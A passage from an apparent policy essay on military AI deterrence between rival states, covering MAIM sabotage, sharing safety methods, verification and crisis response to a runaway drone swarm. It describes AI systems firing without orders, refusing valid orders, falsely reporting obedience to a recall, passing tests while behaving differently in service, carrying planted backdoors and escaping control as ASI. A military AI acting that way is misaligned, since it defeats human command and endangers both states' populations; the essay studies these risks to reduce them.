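B would also have to trust the AI, which might be lying or following A's instructions to lure B into a disastrous attack. As with a suspected refusal, B would need to be much surer of the AI to risk nuclear retaliation than to risk losing a few air bases. A secret deal is therefore more likely to tempt B into attacking when A threatens only limited retaliation.

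## Whether rivals share an interest in each other's alignment

State B might be glad of a disloyal AI in A's forces if it could buy that AI off. But the same AI might also fire on B without orders, which gives B a reason to want it loyal. The argument goes:

1. A's AI may strike B although A's government has not ordered it to.
2. B cannot prevent this by aligning its own AI.
3. So B is safer if A's AI is aligned to A.

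The first premise holds wherever an AI can use force without a person's approval. The second is nearly right. If B's own AI is well aligned, A has less reason to strike B out of fear, but that doesn't stop A's AI from firing on its own. Threats may not deter A's AI either, since B can threaten A's government but perhaps not the AI.

The conclusion also depends on A's government being less dangerous to B than A's AI acting by itself. If there is a 10% chance that A's government orders an unprovoked attack on B during a crisis, then u, the chance of an unprovoked strike, is 10% with an aligned AI, because it would carry out the order. With a misaligned AI that refuses half of such orders but starts an attack itself 3% of the time, u is only about 8%, so B is safer. The argument therefore holds for rivals that mostly want to avoid war, but not for a state that expects its neighbour to invade.

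### What an unprovoked strike costs each side

Rivals' interests coincide most clearly in preventing unprovoked strikes. Suppose state A's AI has a 5% chance of firing on state B in a crisis, B has a 90% chance of retaliating if struck, and each strike does 100 units of damage to its target. The expected damage is 5 units for B and 4.5 for A, so A has almost as much reason as B to prevent the strike.

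This depends on B being able to hit back. If B could do only 10 in damage, A would lose 0.45 on average and might decide that better testing was not worth the delay. A weak state therefore has a strong interest in a powerful rival's AI being aligned, but the rival hardly shares that interest.

### How fear alone can start a war

B may attack even if A's AI has never misbehaved. Suppose again that B wants nothing from A. If B waits, A's AI strikes with probability u and does 100 units of damage. If B strikes first, it destroys most of A's weapons, and A retaliates with probability r = 0.9 but can do only 20 units. B's expected damage is therefore 0.9 × 20 = 18 if it strikes first and 100u if it waits, so B should strike first if it thinks u is above 18%.

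The table gives this limit for other cases. B strikes first if it thinks u is above the figure shown.

| Damage A can still do after B strikes first | If r is 0.9 | If r is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the strike destroys nothing that matters) | 90% | 30% |
| 50 | 45% | 15% |
| 20 | 18% | 6% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 1.5% |

If A's forces can survive an attack, B has to be very frightened before striking first makes sense. Few governments would put the chance of an unprovoked strike by a rival's AI anywhere near 18% on an ordinary day, but in a crisis several fears can add up. Suppose B sees a 10% chance that A's AI fires unprompted and a separate 10% chance that A's leaders strike first because they are worried about B's AI. Neither fear alone would justify an attack, but together they put the chance of a strike by A at 19%, which would.

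B acts on its own estimate of u, which may be wrong. Patell and Guest (2026) similarly argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals may take extreme preventive action against powerful American AI if they see it as a severe enough threat, even if the capability they fear is technically impossible. Rendall and colleagues also expect that unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to strike. Both papers are about AI that upsets the balance of power, and neither tests the claim, but the same reasoning applies to an AI that a rival expects to misfire.

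An alignment failure endangers the state that owns the AI in two ways. If A's AI fires, B may retaliate, and if B expects it to fire, B may attack first. A perfectly aligned AI that B distrusts leaves A no safer from a first strike than a misaligned one would, so A also needs B to believe that its AI is aligned.

### Whether B should want A's AI to retaliate

Rivals' interests seem opposed when an AI might refuse to retaliate, because the refusal would weaken its own state. In the earlier model, a fall in r from 0.9 to 0.3 makes it worthwhile for B to attack if A threatens only to bomb a few air bases, but not if A threatens a major nuclear strike.

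The reply is based on crisis stability. A government that doubts its AI will retaliate may loosen its launch rules, fire early in a crisis or switch to a more hawkish AI, and each of these raises u for B. The table shows another way to reach the same result. When r falls from 0.9 to 0.3, B's limit for striking first falls from 18% to 6%. A can work this out, so it will expect B to attack on much weaker suspicion, which gives A more reason to attack first. A state that only wants to be left alone may therefore prefer its rival's retaliation to be secure.

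Governments have partly accepted this reasoning. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, which helped ensure that either side's retaliation would get through. Patell and Guest note that at some points in the Cold War the United States deliberately built its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war. But both countries also kept building missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's silos, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

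A's confidence in its own AI keeps it calm, whether or not that confidence is justified. An aggressive B would be best off if A trusted an AI that B knew would refuse to retaliate. Two states therefore share an interest in secure retaliation only if neither wants to attack.

### An AI that neither state controls

If A's AI has goals of its own, how evenly A and B share the danger depends on how powerful the AI is. An AI that runs A's air defences and resists being switched off is mainly A's problem, and B may even benefit from it. An AI whose goal is to sink B's navy endangers B first, and then A once B retaliates.

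The two states face more equal danger if the AI is strong enough to escape everyone's control. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a misaligned artificial superintelligence (ASI, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything) could disempower both the United States and China. For China this would be no better than American domination. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a loss of control would threaten even a country's allies, giving them good reason for alarm. These arguments are about a possibility, since nobody has built such an AI.

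Even an equal danger does not give the two states equal reasons to avoid it. Suppose that A's project has a 90% chance of producing an AI that A controls, in which case A gains 50 and B loses 50. Otherwise the AI escapes and both states lose 100. On average, A gains 35 by going ahead and B loses 55. Both want the AI to be aligned if A builds it, but B would much rather A did not build it.

### Sabotaging a rival's project

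*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, predicts that if a state tries to monopolize advanced AI, and may lose control of it, rivals in B's position will cripple its project before it succeeds. Rivals would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and might go on to bomb data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that it already partly exists and that states should make it more stable.

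B may sabotage A's project because it fears that A will lose control of its AI, or that A will keep control and use the AI to dominate B. Hendrycks and Khoja stress the fear of domination, saying that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. If B fears domination, it would sabotage even a perfectly aligned project, because the AI would obey A. If that fear is the stronger motive, better alignment in A's project could make B more eager to stop it.

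Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list what made nuclear deterrence effective, including a clear red line, visible attacks and near-certain retaliation, and find that AI development mostly lacks these. They also note that nuclear weapons are inert and very hard to launch without people, while an AI may act by itself. (A nuclear force run by AI would lose that safeguard too.) They add that China might not dare to sabotage American AI with a cyberattack, because American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one.

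In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superhuman AI, raises a different problem. B is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to make A open its projects to inspection, but without inspection B cannot tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI also expects sabotage only to delay a project. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects but never stopped them, though MIRI says the sample is small. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that rivals would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes.

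Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the critics in September 2025 that comparisons with nuclear retaliation are mistaken, because sabotage comes before the danger arrives and works even if the victim doesn't know who did it. They argue that vague red lines can still deter, as they do for cyberattacks on the American power grid. They also propose one fairly specific red line, a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without people. They expect this stage to last months or years before it produces superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They see escalation and poor intelligence, which worry the critics, as dangers of any race to superintelligence, and they think agreed escalation steps and inspections would reduce them.

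The reply is convincing that preventive sabotage needs neither retaliation nor attribution. It is weaker on whether sabotage can do more than delay. Even the chip blockade that Hendrycks and Khoja describe would last only months or years, though they hope states would use the time to agree on inspections. The reply also doesn't explain how B would recognize a coming loss of control. B would have to judge from outside whether A's AI is aligned, which A's own engineers may be unable to do.

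Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are his personal judgments, but they show how a prediction can be unlikely overall even when each step is more likely than not.

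The threat is even less suitable for military AI already in service. If B attacks the computers that run A's missiles, A may reasonably take the attack as the start of a first strike. Delaney notes that saboteurs could also plant a backdoor in a rival's model, or claim to have done so, to stop the rival from trusting it. Doing this to a deployed force would create the doubt that leads a government to loosen its launch rules.

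Other proposals try to make states less afraid of each other. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to discourage conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. Patell and Guest criticize Hendrycks and Khoja for assuming that states cannot trust their rivals, without considering how a state might build that trust. They suggest, for instance, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern an AI's behaviour. An AI that refused its government's order to overthrow a rival would be less aligned to its state, but it would make the rival safer. Patell and Guest concede, however, that a state may not keep its promise once it has overwhelming power.

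### Why states might not act on the interest

Deterrence may itself give states a reason to choose less restrained AI. In the earlier example of an AI that fires when a situation scores above a threshold, the setting that could deter the greediest rival obeys 84% of valid orders and fires without an order in 16% of tense moments. With r at 0.84, a frightened B that could cut its damage to 20 by striking first would do so if it thought u was above about 17%. If A tuned its AI purely for deterrence, u would therefore be only about one percentage point below the level at which B would attack. The next, more cautious setting fires without an order in only 2.3% of tense moments, but A would have to accept that a rival with enough to gain might attack.

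No state is known to have chosen its military AI this way. But Rendall and colleagues warn that an arms race could lead programmers to loosen restraints, and that whoever ignores safety may reach superintelligence first. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Leaders may also not believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which would lead them to underestimate a rogue AI but also make preventive war less likely. Delaney reports that doubt about whether current methods will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security agencies will be well aware of the stakes,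 and that spying on rivals' AI is already their job. Disbelief matters less for ordinary military AI, because leaders can fear an accidental missile launch without believing in superintelligence.

A state may also understand the danger and still prefer a small shared risk to losing a race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the game as supporters of racing see it. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if neither raced. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the game changes once racing risks catastrophe for everyone.

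How much it changes depends on how bad the catastrophe seems. Suppose each racing state adds an independent chance of a catastrophe that would ruin both.

| Value of a catastrophe to each state | Race whatever the rival does if the added risk is below | Race only if the rival does if the added risk is between | Never race if the added risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 1% | 1% and 2% | 2% |
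| −10 | 7% | 7% and 17% | 17% |

A leader who thinks losing the race would be almost as bad as a catastrophe belongs in the second row. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated this, writing that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). In the middle column, each state would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that the race is under way.

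## Whether rivals should share alignment techniques and safety evidence

If state B is safer when state A's AI is aligned, B has a reason to help A align it. B could publish general research on why AI models misbehave, hand over tools that make a particular system obey, or explain its methods for finding faults. The two states could also show each other evidence that their AI is safe. The table gives a rough judgment of each option. In it, u is the chance that the receiver's forces strike unprovoked, and r is the chance that they retaliate.

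| What a state shares | Does it lower u? | Does it raise r? | Does it add military capability? | Does it reveal the giver's weaknesses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | Slowly, if the receiver applies it | Slowly | A little | Hardly |
| Tools that make a system obey | Yes | Yes | Often a lot | Sometimes |
| Methods for finding faults | Yes, if the receiver repairs the faults | Yes, if the faults include refusals | Some | It shows what the giver tests for |
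| Evidence about its own AI | No, but it can lower the rival's estimate of the giver's u | No, but it can move the rival's estimate of the giver's r either way | No | Possibly a lot |

B can hardly withhold general research, because scientists publish most of it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, though most American safety papers still have no foreign author.

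Techniques for making AI obedient are more sensitive to share because they usually also make a system better at its job, and an army whose AI reliably carries out orders is stronger. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and improves both its safety and its performance.

Methods for finding faults can help an attacker. If A has a test for finding messages that make its AI refuse to fire, B could run the same test on a stolen copy of the AI to learn which messages to send. If the tests become public, A's next model may learn them from its training data and pass without being any safer.

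### What the United States told others about coded locks

The closest precedent for sharing safety techniques with a rival is the American disclosure of coded locks on nuclear weapons. In June 1962, President Kennedy's National Security Action Memorandum 160 ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech at the University of Michigan that he could expect Soviet officials to hear about. He explained what the locks did and why a government would want them, but not how to build one.

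Bucknall and colleagues go a little further, saying that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union. They attribute this to the obvious benefit for both sides and to the simplicity of the early locks, which Americans could explain without giving away weapons secrets. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, but it had its own reasons to want them, and the public record does not show how much the American information contributed.

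In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against unauthorized use "as it deems necessary", so neither had to show the other how its safeguards worked.

American help went much further after the Soviet collapse. The United States paid for armoured blankets, containers and safer rail wagons for moving Russian warheads. Most of what it supplied was used outside the warhead itself. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had been visiting each other since 1992, and a 1994 agreement let the laboratories exchange unclassified information on warhead safety and security.

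China fared differently. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes it as a latecomer to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear security, eager to learn from the United States. But when China sought help with coded locks in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended later that decade amid accusations that China had stolen warhead designs.

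Cooperation resumed on subjects less directly related to weapons, such as guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and the two countries opened a training centre near Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, says strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts still meet, most recently at the centre in July 2026.

The Bush administration faced the same question over Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. The New York Times reported in 2007 that many government nuclear experts wanted to offer Pakistan coded locks because they thought its arsenal was especially vulnerable to terrorists. Other officials feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. Washington gave Pakistan training, helicopters and detection equipment instead. The Pakistanis suspected that American devices in their warheads might contain a secret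 switch for turning them off. Pakistan says it has developed its own locks.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions about sharing nuclear safety technology with rivals, and argues that the complexity of the technology matters as well as the politics. A country can share a simple device by describing the general idea, but much of the know-how behind a complex one is unwritten, so engineers have to work together for a long time and trust each other not to pry. This would explain why Washington could tell Moscow about locks for nuclear weapons at one of the worst moments of the Cold War but would not explain its newer, more complicated locks to China thirty years later. The cases are few, however, and they differ in other ways. In the 1990s, for instance, Washington was much more worried about losing track of Russian warheads than of Chinese ones.

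The nuclear know-how that states shared most easily was the idea of a safeguard, equipment that stays outside the weapon, and procedures for guarding and moving it. For military AI, the equivalents would be the principle that a launch needs a code held by a person, locks outside the model, and procedures for testing a system and taking it out of service. A trained model, its training data and the record of its failures are more like the inside of a warhead, so they would probably be harder to share.

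The comparison fails in two ways. First, Soviet engineers who heard about coded locks still had to build them, but a competent AI team may need only a detailed description of a training method to use it. Second, a coded lock can only lower u, whereas a tool that makes an AI obey can both lower u and raise r.

### Whether help makes the rival more dangerous

State B gains from helping its rival, state A, if A uses the help to prevent strikes that nobody ordered. But a government that trusts its AI more may also use it more. Suppose A lets its AI control missiles for only one month a year, with a 0.1% chance of an unprovoked strike in that month. B then shares a method that cuts the monthly risk to 0.025%. If A now leaves the AI in control all year, the yearly risk is about 0.3%, three times what it was before B helped.

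This objection matters only if distrust of AI keeps A from using it. Distrust probably does hold states back in nuclear command, where militaries are slow to adopt systems they cannot validate. The objection is much weaker for targeting and intelligence, where the United States already uses AI on a large scale despite doubts about human control. B therefore has a better case for sharing safety methods that suit systems already in service than for helping A build a nuclear launch system it would otherwise not trust enough to use.

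Another objection is that an obedient AI would also carry out aggressive orders. In the earlier example of a government that might order an unprovoked attack, B faced a risk of about 8% from the misaligned AI and 10% from an obedient one. A lock that stopped only the attacks nobody ordered would lower the 8% risk to 5%.

B would therefore like to share techniques that make A's AI less likely to fire without orders, but not ones that make it more likely to obey orders to fire. Locks come close to this, and so do tests that look only for unprompted firing. Training methods are harder to separate in this way, because A may be able to use the same method to remove its AI's refusals. A could also turn down help that only makes its AI more cautious, since an AI more reluctant to fire would weaken A's threats.

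Whatever A's intentions, sharing methods lets both states use the same tests, so B better understands what A means when it says that its AI has passed. This helps little if A lies about the result.

### Why a gift of software may look like a trap

A suspicion like Pakistan's of a hidden switch would be stronger for AI, because testing does not reliably find backdoors in trained models. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

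Cryptographers suspected the NSA of planting a weakness in the number tables of the Data Encryption Standard of 1977. In the 1990s they learned that the tables protected it against an attack that was not yet public when the standard appeared, though the agency had also favoured a shorter key, which weakened it. In 2007 cryptographers showed that whoever chose the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard for generating random numbers, could have kept a secret key that predicted its output. The US standards institute withdrew it in 2014, after leaked NSA documents deepened the suspicion. If a rival had offered a state these standards when they appeared, in 1977 and 2006, the state could not have told which was more likely to hide a deliberate weakness.

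Aarne and Petrie write about a proposed processor that would sit on AI chips and let their owner make claims about them that others could verify. They suggest three ways to make such a device acceptable to states that distrust each other:

- International experts could review an existing design and ask its makers to justify every choice.
- The states could design a new device together, so that nobody could slip in an unexplained feature.
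- Each bloc could build its own version of the processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. This might raise the cost of the security parts from about 5% of the chip's price to 10%.

They would also have inspectors test finished devices at random. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production and inspectors tested one in every thousand, the inspectors would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one.

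These remedies suit parts that people can read and explain. They would do little for a trained model, because its maker cannot justify each of its billions of numbers. A is therefore likely to accept a research paper from B more readily than code, and code more readily than a trained model. Aarne and Petrie see a related limit with hardware, where one bloc might make the protective casing for the other's chips but not the processor that controls them, because a deliberate flaw in that processor could let its maker restrict the chips. For the same reason, A would be very unlikely to let a monitoring AI made by B block A's launches.

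### Which research looks safest to share

Bucknall and colleagues considered four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work might advance dangerous capabilities for everyone, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give a malicious partner a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor. They assessed four areas against these risks and judged research on verification and shared protocols to be less difficult than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations.

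Verification here means checking a claim that someone has already made, such as that a model learned from a particular dataset. It tends to reveal less than an evaluation that tries to find out what data the model learned from. But inspectors in a data centre may see its security systems, and a partner could plant a flaw in a jointly built tool to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

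Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model files from theft. They mostly record what all the participants already know, so they reveal little and hardly advance anyone's capabilities. The main drawback is political, because governments and companies have used international standards to favour their own industries.

Shared infrastructure includes computing power, which a partner can divert to other purposes. Joint evaluations can involve secrets, since testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon requires knowing how such weapons work. Bucknall and colleagues do not conclude that states should avoid cooperating in these areas.

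Their rankings are expert judgments, not experimental results, and they left the benefits of cooperating in each area for later work. They also considered AI safety research in general, and military AI would change some of the rankings. A protocol for when an AI may open fire is part of a state's rules of engagement, which it would want to keep secret. Verification might require access to computers inside weapons. A protocol for testing a system before deployment would still be fairly safe to share.

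### The plan to exchange testing practices

In early November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a plan of roughly this kind. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models ahead of release and for making sure that people's judgment still governs the technology, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

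WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that after the 19 November summit in Shenzhen, nobody had said what Trump's joint guardrails with Xi would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Global Times reports that Xi asked at the meeting for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks. That request is broad enough to cover an exchange on testing, but also almost any other talks on AI safety.

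The plan probably does not cover military systems directly, since militaries, unlike companies, put their AI into service without releasing it to customers. Missile forces are also unlikely to be discussed in the two countries' economic and trade consultations, where the first dialogue took place, according to China's commerce ministry as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the summit, Bessent claimed an agreement on human involvement in military decisions, but he presented it as a separate achievement.

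Civilian testing practices could still reach military AI, because armed forces build on commercial models. The United States and China share some concerns about what to test for. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao says that a Chinese safety framework now lists models deceiving their evaluators or breaking out of test environments as risks. The framework is only guidance. China's binding rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, and can require security assessments before a company launches a public service. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has instead proposed placing outside evaluators inside a laboratory while it trains a model.

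China could therefore share its experience with official checks before launch, and American laboratories could share what they learn from evaluating models during training. A good method for detecting models that behave well only when tested would be useful to both countries' militaries.

Competition limits how much either country will share. Bessent argued on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to Reuters. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to include technological cooperation, though they thought the governments might agree to notify each other of incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American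 lead gives him room to talk, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, The Straits Times reports.

### Evidence that does not open the weapon

Nuclear inspectors have sometimes checked a weapon without seeing inside it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only whether it passed, but they never put it into use.

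Fujimoto and Benz point out that these methods rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, and that nothing comparable can detect a harmful tendency in an AI before it acts. Researchers are studying how models work internally, but this research does not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

A state can still offer weaker evidence. State A could describe how it tests its AI, who can stop a deployment and which weapons the AI cannot fire, and it could publish its test results. If the AI never fires without an order in 10,000 simulated tense moments, the true rate of unordered firing is probably below about 0.03% per moment (with 95% confidence). If A's forces face a hundred such moments a year, that still allows up to about a 3% annual chance of an unprovoked strike. The calculation assumes that the simulations resemble real tense moments and that the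 AI does not recognize them as tests.

B would need to know that A had tested the model it uses. A could give B a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model, which is a short code computed from the model's file. The code changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later compare it with the fingerprint of the model on a deployed computer without reading the model. But they would have to trust the device that computes the fingerprint, and A could install another model after they left.

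Sharing the results may weaken A's deterrent. In the earlier threshold example, the AI that fired without an order in only 0.1% of tense moments obeyed just 16% of valid orders. If A proved that its AI's u was that low, B might conclude that the AI would rarely retaliate. However, an AI that is better at recognizing valid orders could have the same u and obey 84% of them, so B's conclusion depends on how skilled it thinks A's engineers are. A could remove this uncertainty by also publishing the results of simulated launch orders, but if the AI refused some of them, B would learn that it might not retaliate.

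B would learn more if it could choose the tests. Suppose A's AI fires on approaching ships once they come within some distance between 0 and 64 miles. By asking about 32 miles and then halving the remaining range each time, B could find that distance to within a mile with six yes-or-no questions. A and B could instead agree on a long list of situations, draw from it at random and reveal only the total number of unauthorized shots. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory to observe military activity, similarly limited how much detail they could see by restricting cameras to an agreed resolution.

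As with a suspected backdoor, A can avoid much of this problem by showing B that enough human-crewed launchers would survive an attack. It can then publish evidence of its AI's restraint with less risk. A small nuclear state that relies on one AI for all its launchers has no such reserve, so it takes the greatest risk by sharing safety evidence, although its rivals may need that evidence most.

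## Joint response when one state loses control of its military AI

In the film *Fail Safe* (1964), an electronic fault sends a group of American nuclear bombers to attack Moscow. Their crews have orders to ignore any voice recall after a certain point, because an enemy could imitate the president. The president calls the Soviet premier, explains what has happened and orders American officers to help the Soviets shoot the bombers down. One bomber still gets through. To prevent a wider war, the president has an American plane destroy New York.

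The president has to reveal where the bombers are and how their defences work, which would help the Soviets against every other American bomber. The premier has some reason to believe that the attack is an accident. Soviet radar can check each position, no second wave follows, and a government faking an accident would be unlikely to reveal secrets it needed for the rest of the attack. No real government would destroy one of its own cities as proof, as the president does with New York.

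Shared tests and safety evidence can make a state less likely to lose control of its military AI, but they can't rule it out, so rivals may one day need a plan like the president's.

### When the bombers are software

The American officers in the film know the bombers' targets because people planned the mission. If an AI had chosen the targets, the state that owned it might not know where it would strike next. Engineers could run a copy of the AI through the same situation to predict its moves and pass the predictions to the rival state, but perhaps not within an hour.

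The president can also send fighters after the bombers, because the fighter pilots still obey him. If copies of one AI ran both the bombers and the fighters, the fighters might not obey him either. An AI that could read the state's military messages might also learn of the plan and change course. The two governments would therefore need a communication line that the AI neither runs nor monitors.

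The film's crews openly ignore the recall, but an AI with its own goals might falsely report that it had obeyed. Neither government could therefore relax its defences on the basis of that report alone.

### Forty minutes at a border

Suppose A's AI controls 300 armed drones and several rocket batteries near the border with B. One night the drones take off without orders and head for B's supply depots. They do not respond to a recall, and they will cross the border in forty minutes.

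When a state's military AI launches armed drones without orders, the officer on duty may assume that someone else ordered the launch. He may also want to restart the system before telling anyone, for fear of being dismissed, as three Indian officers were over the missile India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022. The AI companies whose agents entered outside systems in 2026 took weeks to find out, but the state would have only minutes. An alarm that goes straight to the capital whenever armed drones leave their assigned area would not depend on the officer's decision to report.

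**Warning the rival.** A warning exposes a weakness and may invite B to attack while A's forces are in confusion. Suppose a warning does A 8 units of harm on average, whether or not A stops the drones in time, and war would do it 100. If the drones get through, the chance of war is 50% if A has said nothing and 20% if it has warned B. A warning then reduces A's expected harm from war by 30 units if A fails to stop the drones, so A should give one if it thinks its chance of failing is above about 27%. Officers who are too sure of their restart procedure will stay silent. If an agreement had already made warnings routine and reduced the harm of giving one to 2 units, A should warn B if it thinks its chance of failing is above about 7%.

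A state that loses control of its military AI can give evidence of good faith by warning the target before the first weapon lands. This is stronger evidence than a claim of malfunction, because a deliberate attacker would lose surprise by giving a warning. In the earlier attribution example, a claim of malfunction lowered B's estimate that A had ordered the strike from 70% to only about 60%. If half of innocent states would give a warning in time, but only 5% of guilty ones would, a warning would lower B's estimate from 70% to about 19%.

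A should ask B to shoot down the drones A has lost control of, and give B their routes and radio frequencies. Asking B to hold its fire would be less convincing, because a state attacking on purpose could make the same request to get its drones through. If this information raises the share B destroys from 60% to 90%, 30 drones get through instead of 120. A may be reluctant to share the information because it would also help B against A's other drones, which A would then have to modify.

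**Containing the system.** A can jam its own drones, shoot them down and send crews to cut power to the rocket batteries. It also has to decide whether to switch off the same AI everywhere else, which would leave it open to attack. In the earlier model, a threat to bomb a few air bases (with D = 20 and G = 10) deters B only if r, the chance of retaliation, is above 0.5. Suppose r is 0.9 with the AI on and 0.4 with it off. Switching the AI off everywhere at once would then tempt B to attack. If A replaced the AI in half of its units at a time, r might stay at about 0.65, enough to deter B, but the units still running the AI could misfire. B could make a full shutdown safer for A by pulling its own aircraft back from the border.

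If state A loses control of its military drones, state B might offer to destroy the station that controls them. But B's bombers over A's territory would look like an invasion, and A's remaining systems might fire on them. A would also distrust any software that B offered, since it could contain a backdoor. A could still accept B's radar data, which it can check against its own.

After the Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000, Russia at first refused foreign help and took four days to accept it from Britain and Norway. All 118 men aboard died, though faster help would probably not have saved them. When a small Russian submarine became trapped off Kamchatka in 2005, Russia asked for help much sooner, and a British underwater robot freed all seven people aboard.

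**Settling damages.** If state A admits fault for its AI's attack on state B, it invites further claims and shows every rival that its AI may strike unprovoked. States have avoided this problem by paying without accepting legal liability. The Soviet Union did so after it lost control of the satellite Cosmos 954, which scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in January 1978. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and accepted 3 million in 1981. The United States did the same in 1996, paying 61.8 million US dollars to the families of Iranians killed when an American warship shot down an airliner in 1988. B would probably want faster payment and proof that A had taken the AI out of service.

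### What the Cold War agreements required

The United States and the Soviet Union made four agreements that bear on such a response.

| Agreement | What each state undertook | What it would leave out in the drone case |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | To keep a direct line to the other capital working | Any duty to use it |
| Nuclear accidents, 1971 | To report accidents that risk nuclear war and try to make the weapon harmless | Conventional weapons |
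| Incidents at sea, 1972 | To avoid dangerous manoeuvres and simulated attacks, and to review incidents every year | Forces on land |
| Nuclear risk reduction centres, 1987 | To staff an office around the clock for agreed notices, such as missile launches | Events not on the agreed list |

Washington and Moscow set up a teleprinter hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American carrier aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. He was explaining a movement that Soviet officers might have misread, as state A would have to explain the movements of its drones.

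The 1971 agreement comes closest to a duty to warn. It covers an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Including "unexplained" incidents is useful because a state has to report them before it knows the cause. In the drone case, A would not have to work out whether its AI had gone rogue or a part had failed before calling B.

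Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, US and Soviet naval officers met each year to review complaints. The number of serious incidents fell, although the agreement was probably not the only reason. The navies could discuss a near-collision without admitting fault in public. A state that has lost control of its military AI may stay silent partly to avoid such an admission.

The US and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, created under a 1987 agreement, mostly exchange routine notices, which keeps their staff in practice. In 2013 the two countries agreed to use them for cyber incidents too, which is the nearest precedent for a channel on AI. The centres have also kept working when relations were poor. According to the Kremlin, Russia sent a notice through them about half an hour before it fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024.

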